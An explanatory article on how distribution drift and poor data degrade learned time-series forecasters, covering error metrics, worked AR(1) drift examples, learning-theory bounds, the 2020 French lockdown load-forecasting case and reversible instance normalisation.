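# How drift and poor data degrade learned time-series forecasters, and what zero-shot and few-shot tests show about robustness

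## What does a learned forecaster learn, and what does it take for granted?

A time series is a sequence of measurements taken over time, such as the hourly load on a power grid, the daily sales of a shop or the number of cars that pass a road sensor each hour. Forecasting means estimating the next values from past ones. Grid operators use forecasts to schedule power stations, and retailers use them to order stock. A learned forecaster is a model that fits its parameters to past data and then uses them to turn a stretch of history into a forecast. It can be a regression with four coefficients or a neural network with hundreds of millions of parameters, but in both cases the parameters summarise the period the model was fitted to. The forecasts go wrong when the series stops behaving as it did in that period, or when the data used for fitting were scarce, noisy or faulty.

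### From a series to training pairs

In its simplest form the task is to find a function

$$f_\theta:\ \mathbb{R}^{L}\longrightarrow\mathbb{R}^{H},$$

which is how Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, write it. The L most recent values form the context window, the H values to come form the horizon, and θ stands for the parameters. Richer versions take in several series at once, accept outside information such as a planned promotion, or return a range of outcomes in place of a single number.

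Training data for this function come from cutting one long record into many short ones. Suppose that a workshop with a three-day work cycle uses 10, 12, 17, 11, 13, 18, 12 and 14 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity on eight successive days. With L = 3 and H = 2, a window of five days slides along the record one day at a time, and each position gives one pair:

| Days | Context window | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
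| 1–5 | 10, 12, 17 | 11, 13 |
| 2–6 | 12, 17, 11 | 13, 18 |
| 3–7 | 17, 11, 13 | 18, 12 |
| 4–8 | 11, 13, 18 | 12, 14 |

A record of T values gives T − L − H + 1 pairs, so eight days give four. Training adjusts θ until the forecasts for all the pairs are as close as possible to the true horizons. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (Chen and Wang, 2026) sets out a common criterion, the squared error averaged over all forecast dates and all H steps. For the workshop, a linear model with three weights and a constant for each forecast day brings that error to zero. Its rule is "the value three days earlier, plus 1". No other rule of that form fits, because the four pairs determine the four unknowns for each forecast day. For days 9 and 10, the context window is 18, 12, 14, and the rule gives 19 and 13.

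Real series contain noise, so similar contexts lead to different outcomes. A model that minimises squared error therefore approaches the average of the horizons that followed each kind of context in the training data. More generally, according to Chen and Wang, forecasters of every family model the conditional distribution of the future given the available history, or a feature of it, such as its mean or a quantile.

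### The assumption of persistence

The "plus 1" in the workshop's rule describes the growth over days 1 to 8. If growth stops on day 9 and each day repeats the value from three days earlier, the rule forecasts 1 kWh too much every day. If consumption instead starts to fall by 1 kWh per cycle, the forecasts are 2 kWh too high. Because θ stays fixed after training, the error continues for as long as the new pattern does.

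So the forecaster depends on the relation between context and horizon staying the same. In symbols, with x for the context and y for the horizon, the assumption is

$$p_{\text{training}}(y\mid x)=p_{\text{use}}(y\mid x).$$

A second requirement, on x alone, is that new contexts resemble the training contexts. The workshop's training contexts all lie between 10 and 18 kWh. A linear rule extends predictably to a context near 100 kWh, though its forecast may be wrong, but the training pairs barely constrain what a flexible neural network will output there. Drift can break either requirement, and Berthelier and colleagues treat the two as separate problems.

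A sufficiently flexible model can only partly escape the first condition. Chen and Wang compare the vector autoregression, a classical linear model that applies the same coefficients to every window, with the transformer, a neural network that recomputes the weight of each past value from the window itself. If the training data contain both growing and flat periods, a transformer can forecast growth after a growing window and no growth after a flat one, with no change to θ. But the transformer also learns how to turn a window into weights from the training data, and Chen and Wang note that such conditioning does not by itself specify how the underlying process changes. Some econometric models do specify this, with coefficients that jump at unknown dates or move slowly. Those models need further assumptions, for instance about how large the jumps are and how much data lies between them.

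### Kinds of forecaster

The simplest forecasters have no parameters to fit. The naive rule repeats the last value across the whole horizon. The seasonal naive rule repeats the value from one season earlier, which may be a day, a week or, for the workshop, three days. ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) forecasts a series as a weighted sum of its recent values and recent forecast errors, usually after taking differences between successive values. Linear models compute the whole horizon from the context window in one step, with a weight for each pair of input and output positions. One of them, DLinear, does this separately for the trend and the seasonal part and adds the results. Recurrent networks process the window value by value and carry a running summary forward. Transformers, as described above, compute new weights for each window, and the widely used PatchTST first groups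 neighbouring values into patches. Chen and Wang recount that DLinear, though simpler, matched or beat several early time-series transformers on the benchmarks of the day.

What matters at least as much for robustness is how much data stands behind one set of parameters. Guerron (2026), in *Chronos-2*, a talk on Amazon's forecaster of that name, separates models that practitioners fit to each series, such as ARIMA, from models that they fit to a whole dataset of related series. A pretrained forecaster, or time-series foundation model, goes further: its developer trains it once on a very large collection and users then apply it to new series. Three of these come up often:

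- Chronos-2, from Amazon, has 120 million parameters according to Hugging Face's *Chronos-2* page, and forecasts several related series together.
- TimesFM 2.5, from Google, has 200 million parameters and forecasts one series at a time.
- Moirai 2.0, from Salesforce, drew on a new corpus of 36 million series, as Liu, Aksu and colleagues (2025), in *Moirai 2.0*, report.

All three models output quantiles, which are values below which the outcome should fall with a stated probability. Two of them already have successors. In *TimesFM-3*, Jain and Sen (2026) announced a 330-million-parameter version in August 2026 that handles several series jointly and was trained on a corpus of more than a trillion time points. Amazon followed in December with Chronos-3, which comes in five sizes. Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *Chronos-3* that the second largest beat Chronos-2 on 90% of the tasks Amazon tried.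 Between these releases, Mistral's *Introducing Timestral* (2026) presented a family of four models, the largest with 209 million parameters, that took first place on the field's three main public benchmarks.

In *The Few Govern the Many*, Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained two families of forecasters at four sizes each, from under 100 million to more than 1.7 billion parameters. The larger models were not consistently more accurate.

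Pretraining changes the persistence assumption but doesn't remove it. The assumption becomes that a series will behave like something in the training collection, rather than that it will go on as before. The collection also comes from the past. For TimesFM 2.5, *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) lists page views of Wikimedia sites up to November 2023, Google search trends up to the end of 2022, synthetic series and a public pretraining collection.

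### Measures of error

Say that the workshop in fact uses 21 kWh on day 9 and 12 kWh on day 10. With $y_h$ for the true value at step h and $\hat y_h$ for the forecast, the two commonest measures are the mean absolute error and the mean squared error:

$$\text{MAE}=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}|y_h-\hat y_h|,\qquad \text{MSE}=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}(y_h-\hat y_h)^2.$$

| Forecaster | Day 9 (true: 21) | Day 10 (true: 12) | MAE | MSE |
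|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted linear rule | 19 | 13 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Seasonal naive | 18 | 12 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Naive | 14 | 14 | 4.5 | 26.5 |

The fitted rule and the seasonal naive rule tie on MAE, but the fitted rule wins on MSE because squaring penalises the seasonal naive rule's single miss of 3 kWh more than the fitted rule's two misses of 2 and 1 kWh. A paper that reports only MAE can therefore rank the same models differently from one that reports only MSE.

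Both measures depend on the units, which rules out averaging over a workshop and a national grid. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides the MAE by the average error that a naive rule makes within the training part of n values:

$$\text{MASE}=\frac{\text{MAE}}{\dfrac{1}{n-m}\displaystyle\sum_{t=m+1}^{n}|y_t-y_{t-m}|},$$

where m is the length of the season. Over days 1 to 8 the seasonal naive rule (m = 3) is wrong by exactly 1 kWh each time, so the fitted rule has a MASE of 1.5. With m = 1 the denominator is 4 and the same forecast scores 0.375. Note also that the seasonal naive rule itself scores 1.5 on days 9 and 10, not 1, because the denominator comes from the calmer training days. If a series becomes harder to forecast after training, every model's MASE rises.

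Public leaderboards often remove this effect by dividing a model's score by that of the seasonal naive rule, which repeats the last season, on the same test. The Forecasting Company's *Introducing t0-beta* (2026) gives TimesFM-3 a relative MASE of 0.667 over the 97 test configurations of GIFT-Eval, one of the three main benchmarks, so the model's typical error was about a third lower than the rule's.

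Quantile forecasts need a measure of their own. For a forecast $\hat y$ of the quantile at level q, the quantile loss is

$$\rho_q(y,\hat y)=\begin{cases} q\,(y-\hat y) & \text{if } y\ge \hat y,\\ (1-q)\,(\hat y-y) & \text{if } y<\hat y.\end{cases}$$

For the 90% quantile on day 9, when the true value is 21 kWh, a forecast of 20 is 1 too low and has a loss of 0.9, while a forecast of 22 is 1 too high and has a loss of 0.1. Because forecasting too low is penalized nine times as heavily, the forecast with the lowest average loss is the value that nine outcomes in ten stay below. At q = 0.5, the loss is half the absolute error. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which many leaderboards show next to MASE, is twice the quantile loss averaged over all levels between 0 and 1.

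### Splitting the record, and the usual datasets

A score means little unless the test data played no part in training. Forecasting researchers split the record by date, training the model on the earliest part, using the next part for validation, where they choose settings such as the learning rate, and testing on the last. A random split, common in many fields, would leave near-copies of the test windows in the training set, because neighbouring windows of a time series share all but one of their L + H values. With a split by date, the test error combines the effect of any changes after the training period with the error the model would have made anyway.

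A handful of datasets recur in this literature. Qiu and colleagues list the variables and total observations of each, from which the number of time steps follows by division:

| Dataset | Content | Interval | Variables | Time steps | Span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, ETTh2 | Load and oil temperature of electricity transformers | 1 hour | 7 | 17,420 | 2 years |
| ETTm1, ETTm2 | The same | 15 minutes | 7 | 69,680 | 2 years |
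| Electricity (ECL) | Consumption of individual customers | 1 hour | 321 | 26,304 | 3 years |
| Traffic | Road occupancy at individual sensors | 1 hour | 862 | 17,544 | 2 years |
| Weather | Measurements at one weather station | 10 minutes | 21 | 52,696 | 1 year |

The Traffic dataset has 124 times as many observations as ETTh1 but covers no more time. The extra observations come from additional sensors, all recording the same two years of holidays and roadworks. The Weather dataset covers a single calendar year. Under the customary split of 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing, training ends in mid-September and the test runs from mid-October to December, so the training data contain no earlier example of the test season.

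Papers that use these datasets usually standardise each variable by subtracting its training mean and dividing by its training standard deviation. An MSE of 1 is then roughly the error of always forecasting that mean, if the series has not drifted.

### Full-shot, few-shot and zero-shot

The three standard test settings differ in how much of the target dataset a model trains on, and ETTh1 can illustrate all three. By convention, its first 8,640 hours (twelve 30-day months) are used for training, with 2,880 hours each for validation and testing. Qiu and colleagues use a context window of 336 hours and a horizon of 96 hours, which gives 8,640 − 336 − 96 + 1 = 8,209 training pairs for each variable.

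Full-shot forecasting uses all the training pairs. Few-shot forecasting uses a small part of the training data, usually 10% or 5%, and leaves the test data unchanged. Ten per cent of the hours is 36 days, which gives 433 pairs per variable. Five per cent is 18 days, or 432 hours, which is the length of one context window plus one horizon, so it gives only one pair per variable. A researcher who instead takes 5% of the pairs keeps 410, so two tests labelled "5%" can differ in difficulty. The model may start from random or pretrained parameters.

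In the zero-shot setting, the model does not train on ETTh1. It receives 336 hours of history and forecasts the next 96 with its parameters unchanged, which tests whether relations learned from other series apply to ETTh1. The seasonal naive rule is a natural baseline because it also requires no fitting to ETTh1.

"Few-shot" has a second meaning in recent work. Sen and Zhou (2025), in *Time series foundation models can be few-shot learners*, include example series in a pretrained forecaster's input when it forecasts. The model is not trained on the target dataset, and the results are not comparable with results from the 5% and 10% tests.

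## How do changes in a series over time raise forecast error?

A change in a series can produce contexts unlike those in the training data, or it can change what follows a given context. How much the error rises depends on what changed and how far ahead the forecast is.

### Changes in the inputs and changes in the relation

Berthelier and colleagues distinguish three shifts. With $P_X$ for the distribution of context windows and $P_{Y\mid X}$ for the distribution of horizons given the context, they are:

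- Temporal shift: for the same series, $P_X$ differs between the training period and the test period. The average level of one road sensor in the Traffic dataset, for example, moves between the two.
- Spatial shift: over the same period, $P_X$ differs between the series used for training and the series to be forecast. Two solar sites can have the same daily shape at very different scales.
- Conditional shift: $P_{Y\mid X}$ differs between periods or between series. One customer in the Electricity dataset has nearly identical context windows that lead to different horizons.

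Spatial shift is a difference between series rather than a change over time, and it can affect a pretrained forecaster whenever a user applies it to a new series. Temporal and spatial shifts raise forecast error when the model is in use. A conditional shift can also impair training. Suppose the same context preceded a value of 40 in one half of the training record and 60 in the other. A model that minimises squared error will forecast 50, which is wrong in both halves.

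Terminology varies a lot between fields. Many machine-learning researchers call a change in $P_X$ covariate shift and a change in $P_{Y\mid X}$ concept drift, and the overview *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists seven names for concept drift alone. Zhao, Liu and Prakash (2025) observe in *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift* that forecasting research has mostly dealt with changes in the marginal distributions, usually through normalisation, and has paid less attention to concept drift. One obstacle is that many existing remedies need a label for the environment each example comes from, which time-series datasets rarely have.

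In real series, the two distributions tend to change together, although formal definitions of drift often hold one fixed while the other changes.

### A worked example

Take a series in which each value keeps 80% of the previous value's distance from the mean and adds fresh noise:

$$y_t=\mu+0.8\,(y_{t-1}-\mu)+\varepsilon_t,\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon_t)=4.$$

This is a first-order autoregression, or AR(1), with coefficient 0.8. Say that a forecaster has learned the coefficient and the mean, μ = 50, exactly. Its forecast h steps ahead is

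$$\hat y_{t+h}=50+0.8^h\,(y_t-50).$$

The forecast starts near the last observation and moves toward the mean as the horizon h grows. If the process doesn't change, the only error comes from noise after the forecast date, and the MSE is $4(1-0.8^{2h})/(1-0.8^2)$, which is 4 at one step and 11.1 at 24 steps.

Now let the true mean move to 60. The best forecast becomes $60+0.8^h(y_t-60)$, and subtracting the old forecast from it leaves a bias of

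$$(1-0.8^h)\times 10.$$

One step ahead, the bias is 2, and its square adds to the noise variance, which doubles the MSE from 4 to 8. At 24 steps, a bias of 9.95 raises the MSE from 11.1 to 110.2.

The horizon matters because longer-range forecasts put more weight on the old mean. One step ahead, the forecast puts 80% of its weight on the last observation, which already reflects the new conditions, and 20% on the old mean. At 24 steps, the weight on the last observation is only $0.8^{24}$, or about 0.005, so the forecast is almost entirely the old mean.

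Suppose instead that the mean stays at 50 and the coefficient falls to 0.3. The one-step forecast now carries over too much of the last deviation. The excess is half of that deviation, so the MSE becomes

$$4+(0.8-0.3)^2\times\frac{4}{1-0.3^2}\approx 5.1,$$

where the fraction is the variance of the series under the new coefficient. The full pattern across horizons is as follows:

| MSE at horizon | 1 step | 3 steps | 6 steps | 24 steps |
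|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4.0 | 8.2 | 10.3 | 11.1 |
| Mean moves by 10 | 8.0 | 32.0 | 64.8 | 110.2 |
| Coefficient falls to 0.3 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| Best possible with coefficient 0.3 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

The third row shows that comparing test error with earlier error can mislead as a measure of degradation. From the second step onwards, the outdated forecaster has a lower MSE than before the change, because a series with coefficient 0.3 stays closer to its mean and is easier to forecast. But its one-step error is 27% above the best possible. Conversely, if the noise variance rises from 4 to 9 and nothing else changes, the one-step MSE rises to 9 even though the point forecast is still the best available. Quantile forecasts fitted to the old noise would, however, be too narrow.

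Rescaling the input can't repair the coefficient. Whatever centre m and scale s a method takes from the context window, applying the learned rule to the rescaled value and then reversing the rescaling gives

$$m+s\times 0.8\times\frac{y_t-m}{s}=m+0.8\,(y_t-m).$$

The scale cancels, but the outdated 0.8 remains. Instance normalisation uses the window's own mean as m, so it can help with the change in level but not with the change that made 0.8 outdated.

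The example also shows that whether a change counts as input shift or conditional shift depends on how the forecaster represents the data. When the mean moves to 60, the contexts move up, and the relation between raw values changes too, since a value of 50 used to precede 50 on average and now precedes 52. The relation stays the same only if values are measured as distances from the current mean. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives sensor recalibration as a typical cause of covariate shift. But for a forecaster with a fixed mean, a recalibration that adds 10 to every reading also changes the relation, and has the same effect as the shift in the second row of the table.

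### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

Changes also differ in speed, which *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) measures as the number of samples from the start of the drift until the new pattern is established. A sudden change, such as an equipment failure or the first COVID-19 lockdowns, takes effect at a single point. A gradual change takes longer. Some researchers call a change "gradual" only when the old and new patterns alternate and the new one becomes more common, and call a slow passage through intermediate states "incremental".

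A sudden change causes an error that no forecaster could avoid without outside information. If every value jumps by 10 overnight, a forecast issued the evening before is 10 too low on average at every step, even with perfect parameters. The smaller biases in the worked example apply to forecasts issued after the change, when it could be detected from the context.

When the mean changes gradually, most of the increase in error comes late, because the MSE includes the square of the bias. When the mean has moved by 5, half of the eventual 10, the one-step MSE is 5 and the 24-step MSE is about 36, with three quarters of the eventual increase still to come. Someone monitoring one-step error would see little cause for alarm at that point.

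In recurring change, a series returns to a pattern it has shown before, as it does every weekend. The training data then contain examples of both regimes, but the forecaster can tell them apart only if its inputs indicate which one applies. Suppose the mean alternates between long spells at 50 and long spells at 60, and the forecaster has a coefficient of 0.8 and a single mean of 55. It will have a 24-step MSE of about 36 in both regimes, and more data of the same kind will not reduce it. If the spells follow the calendar, a calendar input that marks the regime removes the bias.

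How long a sudden change keeps raising forecast error depends on how the method uses history. *SynForecast* (Sprangers, Challu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with artificial monthly series of 144 values. Each panel of 300 series was generated twice from the same random seeds, once without a jump and once with a single jump of three times the series' median standard deviation. Three methods then forecast the last 18 values of both versions. Because the versions are identical up to the jump, the difference in MASE isolates the jump's effect.

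A jump raised the error of the seasonal naive rule only when it fell within the last season. If the jump came six months before the forecast date, for example, half of the twelve values that the rule repeats are still at the old level. Any jump six or more months back slightly raised the error of AutoETS, an automatic form of exponential smoothing, but a jump at six months affected it far less than it affected the other two methods. Exponential smoothing corrects its estimate of the level by a fraction of each new error. With a fraction of one half, less than 2% of the jump would remain uncorrected after six values. The third method, a neural network called NHITS, takes only the last 18 values as input, so jumps within that window affected it strongly while earlier ones had little effect.

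With a short context window, an old break soon drops out of the forecaster's input, but the forecaster can also learn less about slow patterns. Sprangers and colleagues used clean artificial series and one size of jump, so their results are better evidence of how a jump raises forecast error than of how much it raises error in practice.

### What learning theory can guarantee

In the AR(1) example the size of the change was known. Learning theory asks what anyone can promise about future error without knowing it. Kuznetsov and Mohri (2018), in *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series*, proved a bound that requires neither a stable process nor one whose distant values become independent. Let $f(Z_t)$ be the error of a forecasting rule on the training pair at time t, and let the weights $q_t$ say how much each pair counts. With high probability, every rule in the chosen family satisfies

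$$\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[f(Z_{T+1})\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_T\big]}_{\text{expected error on the next value}}\ \le\ \underbrace{\sum_{t=1}^{T}q_t f(Z_t)}_{\text{weighted training error}}+\ \operatorname{disc}(q)\ +\ \text{complexity term}.$$

The complexity term grows with the richness of the family of rules and shrinks as the weights spread over more data. The remaining term, the discrepancy, measures how far the process has moved:

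$$\operatorname{disc}(q)=\sup_{f}\Big(\mathbb E\big[f(Z_{T+1})\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_T\big]-\sum_{t=1}^{T}q_t\,\mathbb E\big[f(Z_t)\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_{t-1}\big]\Big).$$

The discrepancy of a family of rules is the largest amount by which any rule's expected error on the next value exceeds its average expected error over the training period. When the mean of the AR(1) series moves by 10, the fitted rule's expected one-step error rises from 4 in training to 8, so the discrepancy of any family that contains this rule is at least 4.

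Adding more data from before the change does not change that gap. Putting all the weight on recent data may close it, but this increases the complexity term, which the weights enter through $\lVert q\rVert_2$. This norm is $1/\sqrt n$ for equal weights on n points, so going from 3,000 points to the last 20 raises it from 0.018 to 0.22, roughly twelvefold. Anyone who refits a model after a break therefore has to choose between including misleading old data and relying on a small number of new points.

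The discrepancy measures only changes that affect the error of some rule in the family. Kuznetsov and Mohri give the example of a marker that moves up or down one place at a time with fixed probabilities. The distribution of its position can change for a long time, but if every rule in the family forecasts "current position plus a constant", each rule's expected error is the same wherever the marker is, so the discrepancy is zero.

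The discrepancy can't be computed directly because its definition includes the expected error on the next value, which nobody has observed. Kuznetsov and Mohri therefore assume that the last s observations resemble the next one. The discrepancy then splits into the gap between those s observations and the rest of the training data, which they can estimate, and the gap between those s observations and the future, which they have to assume is small. The second gap is at most $\tfrac{s+1}{2}M\gamma$, where M is the largest possible error and γ is the largest change in the distribution from one step to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1. With slow drift the bound can be informative. For example, if s = 20 and γ = 0.01, it is about a tenth of M. With a sudden break, such as the start of a lockdown, γ can approach 1 and the bound exceeds M, which makes it uninformative.

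Their experiments show the cost of having to estimate. They generated series of 3,000 values from AR(1) processes with a noise variance of 0.0025 and refitted each method every 25 steps. Their own method gives less weight to training points with a high discrepancy. One version received the true discrepancies and another estimated them from the last 20 values. The table gives the MSE multiplied by 1,000, so the noise alone accounts for 2.5:

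| Coefficient of the series | True discrepancies | Estimated discrepancies | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps from 0.9 to −0.9 and back | 3.14 | 3.74 | 5.72 |
| Slides from 1 to −1 | 2.80 | 3.53 | 4.35 |
| Switches at random between −0.5 and 0.9 | 3.28 | 3.89 | 4.07 |
| Stays at −0.5 | 2.57 | 2.89 | 2.59 |

On the series with jumps, estimating the discrepancies doubled the error above the noise, from about 0.6 to 1.2. On the series that never changes, the method with estimated discrepancies did worse than ARIMA, presumably because 20 noisy values can look like drift when there is none. On eight real series, mostly prices and exchange rates, the same method beat ARIMA on five and did not differ significantly from it on the other three.

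### A real case: French electricity demand in 2020

France's first COVID-19 lockdown changed electricity consumption within days. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) measured the effect on the kind of model that their employer, the electricity company EDF, relies on. This generalised additive model (GAM) sums smooth functions of inputs such as temperature and time of year, together with terms for the type of day and for the load one day and one week earlier. They fitted a separate model for each half-hour of the day to data from January 2012 to August 2019, then kept the parameters fixed. They used observed temperatures instead of forecasts, so weather forecast errors do not affect the results.

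The table gives the mean absolute percentage error, which is the average error as a share of the true load, and the root mean squared error in megawatts (MW):

| Model | 1 Sept 2019 – 15 March 2020 | 16 March – 15 April 2020 | 16 April – 7 June 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAM | 1.39%, 1,085 MW | 4.83%, 2,961 MW | 3.12%, 1,753 MW |
| ARIMA | 4.10%, 3,341 MW | 5.44%, 3,248 MW | 5.59%, 3,135 MW |

The GAM's percentage error rose 3.5-fold in the first month, and its error in megawatts rose 2.7-fold. The percentage error rose more partly because the load was smaller, which made the same miss a larger share of it. ARIMA degraded far less, and its error in megawatts even fell slightly. But ARIMA had been so much less accurate to begin with that the GAM remained the more accurate model throughout the lockdown.

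The GAM overestimated load, as a forecaster with an outdated mean would. The relation between successive days also changed. Before the lockdown, load rose from Sunday to Monday and fell from Friday to Saturday. During the lockdown, the daily profile of weekdays came to resemble Saturday's. When Obst and colleagues adapted the model to lockdown data, only the coefficients on past load changed appreciably. The weight of the previous day's load fell for working days, most of all for Mondays, and rose for Saturdays. These are real changes of the same kind as the AR(1) coefficient's drop from 0.8 to 0.3.

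The change was more complicated than every day becoming a Saturday. A GAM that treated each day as a Saturday had an error of 6.09% in the first month, worse than the unmodified model, because its forecasts were too low. The best single model that updated itself as data arrived had an error of 2.73%. Updating therefore removed much of the added error within weeks, though the error remained about twice its earlier level.

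The reference period covers autumn and winter, but the lockdown fell in spring, so the rise in error mixes the effect of the lockdown with that of the season. Most real cases share this weakness. The timing and the consistent overforecasting make the lockdown the obvious main cause, but the factor of 3.5 does not isolate its effect.

Some apparent conditional shift comes from a missing input. In March 2020, the same load history was followed by different demand than before because people stayed at home, which load history alone doesn't record. *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021) added data on people's movements to several day-ahead load models and reduced their errors during lockdown by roughly 25–40%. The simple linear correction needed very few lockdown observations and worked because the movement data captured the change in behaviour.

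Adapting quickly is risky when the change is temporary. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) examined forecasts for a full year ahead in France and Germany. Its model took the level of load from exponential smoothing, which extends the latest level into the future. Forecasts issued in spring 2020 therefore extended the lockdown level and stayed too low for much of the following year, after demand had recovered. This is like a forecaster in the AR(1) example that switches to the new mean of 60 just before the series returns to 50, and the long horizon again made the error large. A variant with an input for lockdown days kept the level near its earlier range and attributed a drop of 5.6 gigawatts in France and 3.3 in Germany to the lockdowns. But it used the actual lockdown dates, which nobody knew when the forecasts would have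 been issued.

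## Does rescaling each input window protect against drift?

The most common defence against drift in neural forecasters avoids refitting, which requires new data that arrive slowly. It rescales each context window by the window's own mean and standard deviation, passes the result to the network, and reverses the rescaling on the forecast. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022) proposed the standard version, RevIN, in *Reversible Instance Normalization for Accurate Time-Series Forecasting against Distribution Shift*. RevIN removes changes in level and scale but not other changes, and a few extreme values in the window can make it harmful.

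### How RevIN works

Let $\mu_x$ and $\sigma_x$ be the mean and standard deviation of the context window x, and let g be the network. RevIN computes

$$\tilde x=\alpha\,\frac{x-\mu_x}{\sigma_x}+\beta,\qquad \hat y=\sigma_x\,\frac{g(\tilde x)-\beta}{\alpha}+\mu_x.$$

The steps are:

1. Compute $\mu_x$ and $\sigma_x$ from the context window alone.
2. Subtract $\mu_x$ from every value and divide by $\sigma_x$.
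3. Multiply by α and add β, two numbers that training sets and that stay the same for every window.
4. Let the network forecast from the rescaled window.
5. Undo step 3 and then step 2 on the network's output.

Take α = 1 and β = 0, and suppose that the network has learned to answer the rescaled window −1, 0, 1 with 1.5:

| Context window | Mean | Standard deviation | Network input | Network output | Forecast |
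|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48, 50, 52 | 50 | 2 | −1, 0, 1 | 1.5 | 53 |
| 58, 60, 62 | 60 | 2 | −1, 0, 1 | 1.5 | 63 |
| 96, 100, 104 | 100 | 4 | −1, 0, 1 | 1.5 | 106 |

The network receives the same input three times, so it needs no experience of series near 60 or 100.

In the AR(1) example with coefficient 0.8, a forecaster with a fixed mean of 50 had a 24-step MSE of 11.1 before the mean moved by 10, and 110.2 afterwards. A forecaster that instead uses the mean of the last 96 values has an MSE of about 12.1 before the change, and again once all 96 values come from after it. When the mean is stable, its error is about 9% higher than the fixed-mean forecaster's was before the change, because the window's mean is only an estimate of the true one.

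Rescaling also takes effect gradually. If every value jumps by 10 and only the last 24 of the 96 values come after the jump, the window's mean is 52.5 on average and the MSE is still about 68. A window of 24 values would adjust four times as fast, but its MSE would be about 14.5 when the level is stable.

For linear forecasters, Toner and Darlow (2024), in *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models*, worked out exactly what RevIN changes. A linear model with RevIN can produce every forecast of the form

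$$\hat y=\tilde A x+\sigma_x b$$

in which each row of the matrix $\tilde A$ sums to 1, and no others. If every value in the window rises by 10, a weighted sum whose weights add up to 1 also rises by 10. The same set of forecasts is available with or without α and β, so in a linear model these two parameters add nothing.

### What the rescaling guarantees

The pattern in the table holds for any network. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, state it as their Proposition 1, adapting a result from image denoising. With α = 1 and β = 0, RevIN's forecast is

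$$f(x)=\mu_x+\sigma_x\,g(z),\qquad z=\frac{x-\mu_x}{\sigma_x}.$$

If $\sigma_x$ is above zero, then for any function g, every a > 0 and every b,

$$f(ax+b)=a\,f(x)+b.$$

This property is called affine equivariance. The proof takes three steps. Scaling and shifting the window does the same to its mean, which becomes $a\mu_x+b$. The standard deviation ignores the shift and becomes $a\sigma_x$. The network's input therefore stays the same:

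$$\frac{(ax+b)-(a\mu_x+b)}{a\sigma_x}=\frac{x-\mu_x}{\sigma_x}=z.$$

Reversing the rescaling then gives

$$f(ax+b)=(a\mu_x+b)+a\sigma_x\,g(z)=a\,\big(\mu_x+\sigma_x\,g(z)\big)+b=a\,f(x)+b.$$

If the context and horizon both move up by b, the forecast also moves up by b and the error doesn't change, however large b is. If both are multiplied by a, the absolute error is also multiplied by a, but it remains the same fraction of the series' variation.

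Bishi and colleagues checked this on two released models. Doubling a real window exactly doubled Chronos-2's forecasts. Adding 1,000 to the window changed the model's MAE by 0.78%, a difference they attribute to low-precision arithmetic. For TimesFM 2.5, the largest relative deviation was below 2 × 10⁻⁷.

The guarantee requires context and horizon to undergo the same change. A jump at the forecast date affects only the horizon, so no rescaling of the context can anticipate it. Nor does the guarantee cover changes that are not a shift or a stretch of the whole window:

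- Shape: if a sharp evening peak in electricity demand becomes a broad plateau, the rescaled window shows a plateau too.
- Timing: if the morning rush moves from 8 to 10 o'clock, it does so in the rescaled window as well.
- Dependence: if the AR(1) coefficient falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the outdated 0.8 survives the rescaling, as the previous section showed.

A network may still handle such changes if its training data contained similar ones, but RevIN does not help it do so. Weekend traffic is a real example of such a change, and Bishi and colleagues found higher errors on it despite the rescaling.

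Equivariance can also be the wrong property. Berthelier and colleagues give the example of a signal that saturates. Suppose a meter cannot read above 100. After 48, 50, 52 the next value is 54, but after 96, 98, 100 it is 100 again. RevIN rescales both windows to −1, 0, 1, although the correct output is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. If the two cases are equally common, a network trained on squared error will output 1.5 for both and forecast 53 and 101, the second of which is impossible. Rescaling has removed the level, which distinguished the two cases, so here RevIN has introduced a conditional shift that the raw windows did not have.

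### Which parts of RevIN help

Berthelier and colleagues trained PatchTST with different parts of RevIN switched on and tested it on later dates and on customers or sensors absent from training. Their baseline rescales all the data with one mean and one standard deviation for the whole dataset. The table gives the MSE, whose units differ between datasets, averaged over five random seeds except for Traffic with the long horizon, which they ran once. Solar records solar power output, and "168–24" means a window of 168 steps and a horizon of 24.

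| Dataset and setting | Global rescaling | RevIN | RevIN without α and β | RevIN, loss on rescaled values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 168–24 | 23.55 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Electricity, 504–504 | 23.04 | 1.22 | 1.23 | 0.87 |
| Solar, 168–24 | 2.35 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 1.30 |
| Solar, 504–504 | 3.59 | 2.13 | 2.13 | 2.07 |
| Traffic, 168–24 | 6.51 | 7.30 | 7.30 | 7.27 |
| Traffic, 504–504 | 6.99 | 8.28 | 8.29 | 8.25 |

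On Electricity, RevIN cut the error 25-fold in the first setting, mostly because the test customers were new and a single mean and standard deviation suit customers of very different sizes badly, rather than because it protects against drift. For customers in the training data, where only the dates were new, RevIN cut the MSE from 20.56 to 8.52. With DLinear and 504-hour windows, its effect on the error for these customers ranged from an 8% reduction to a 4% increase.

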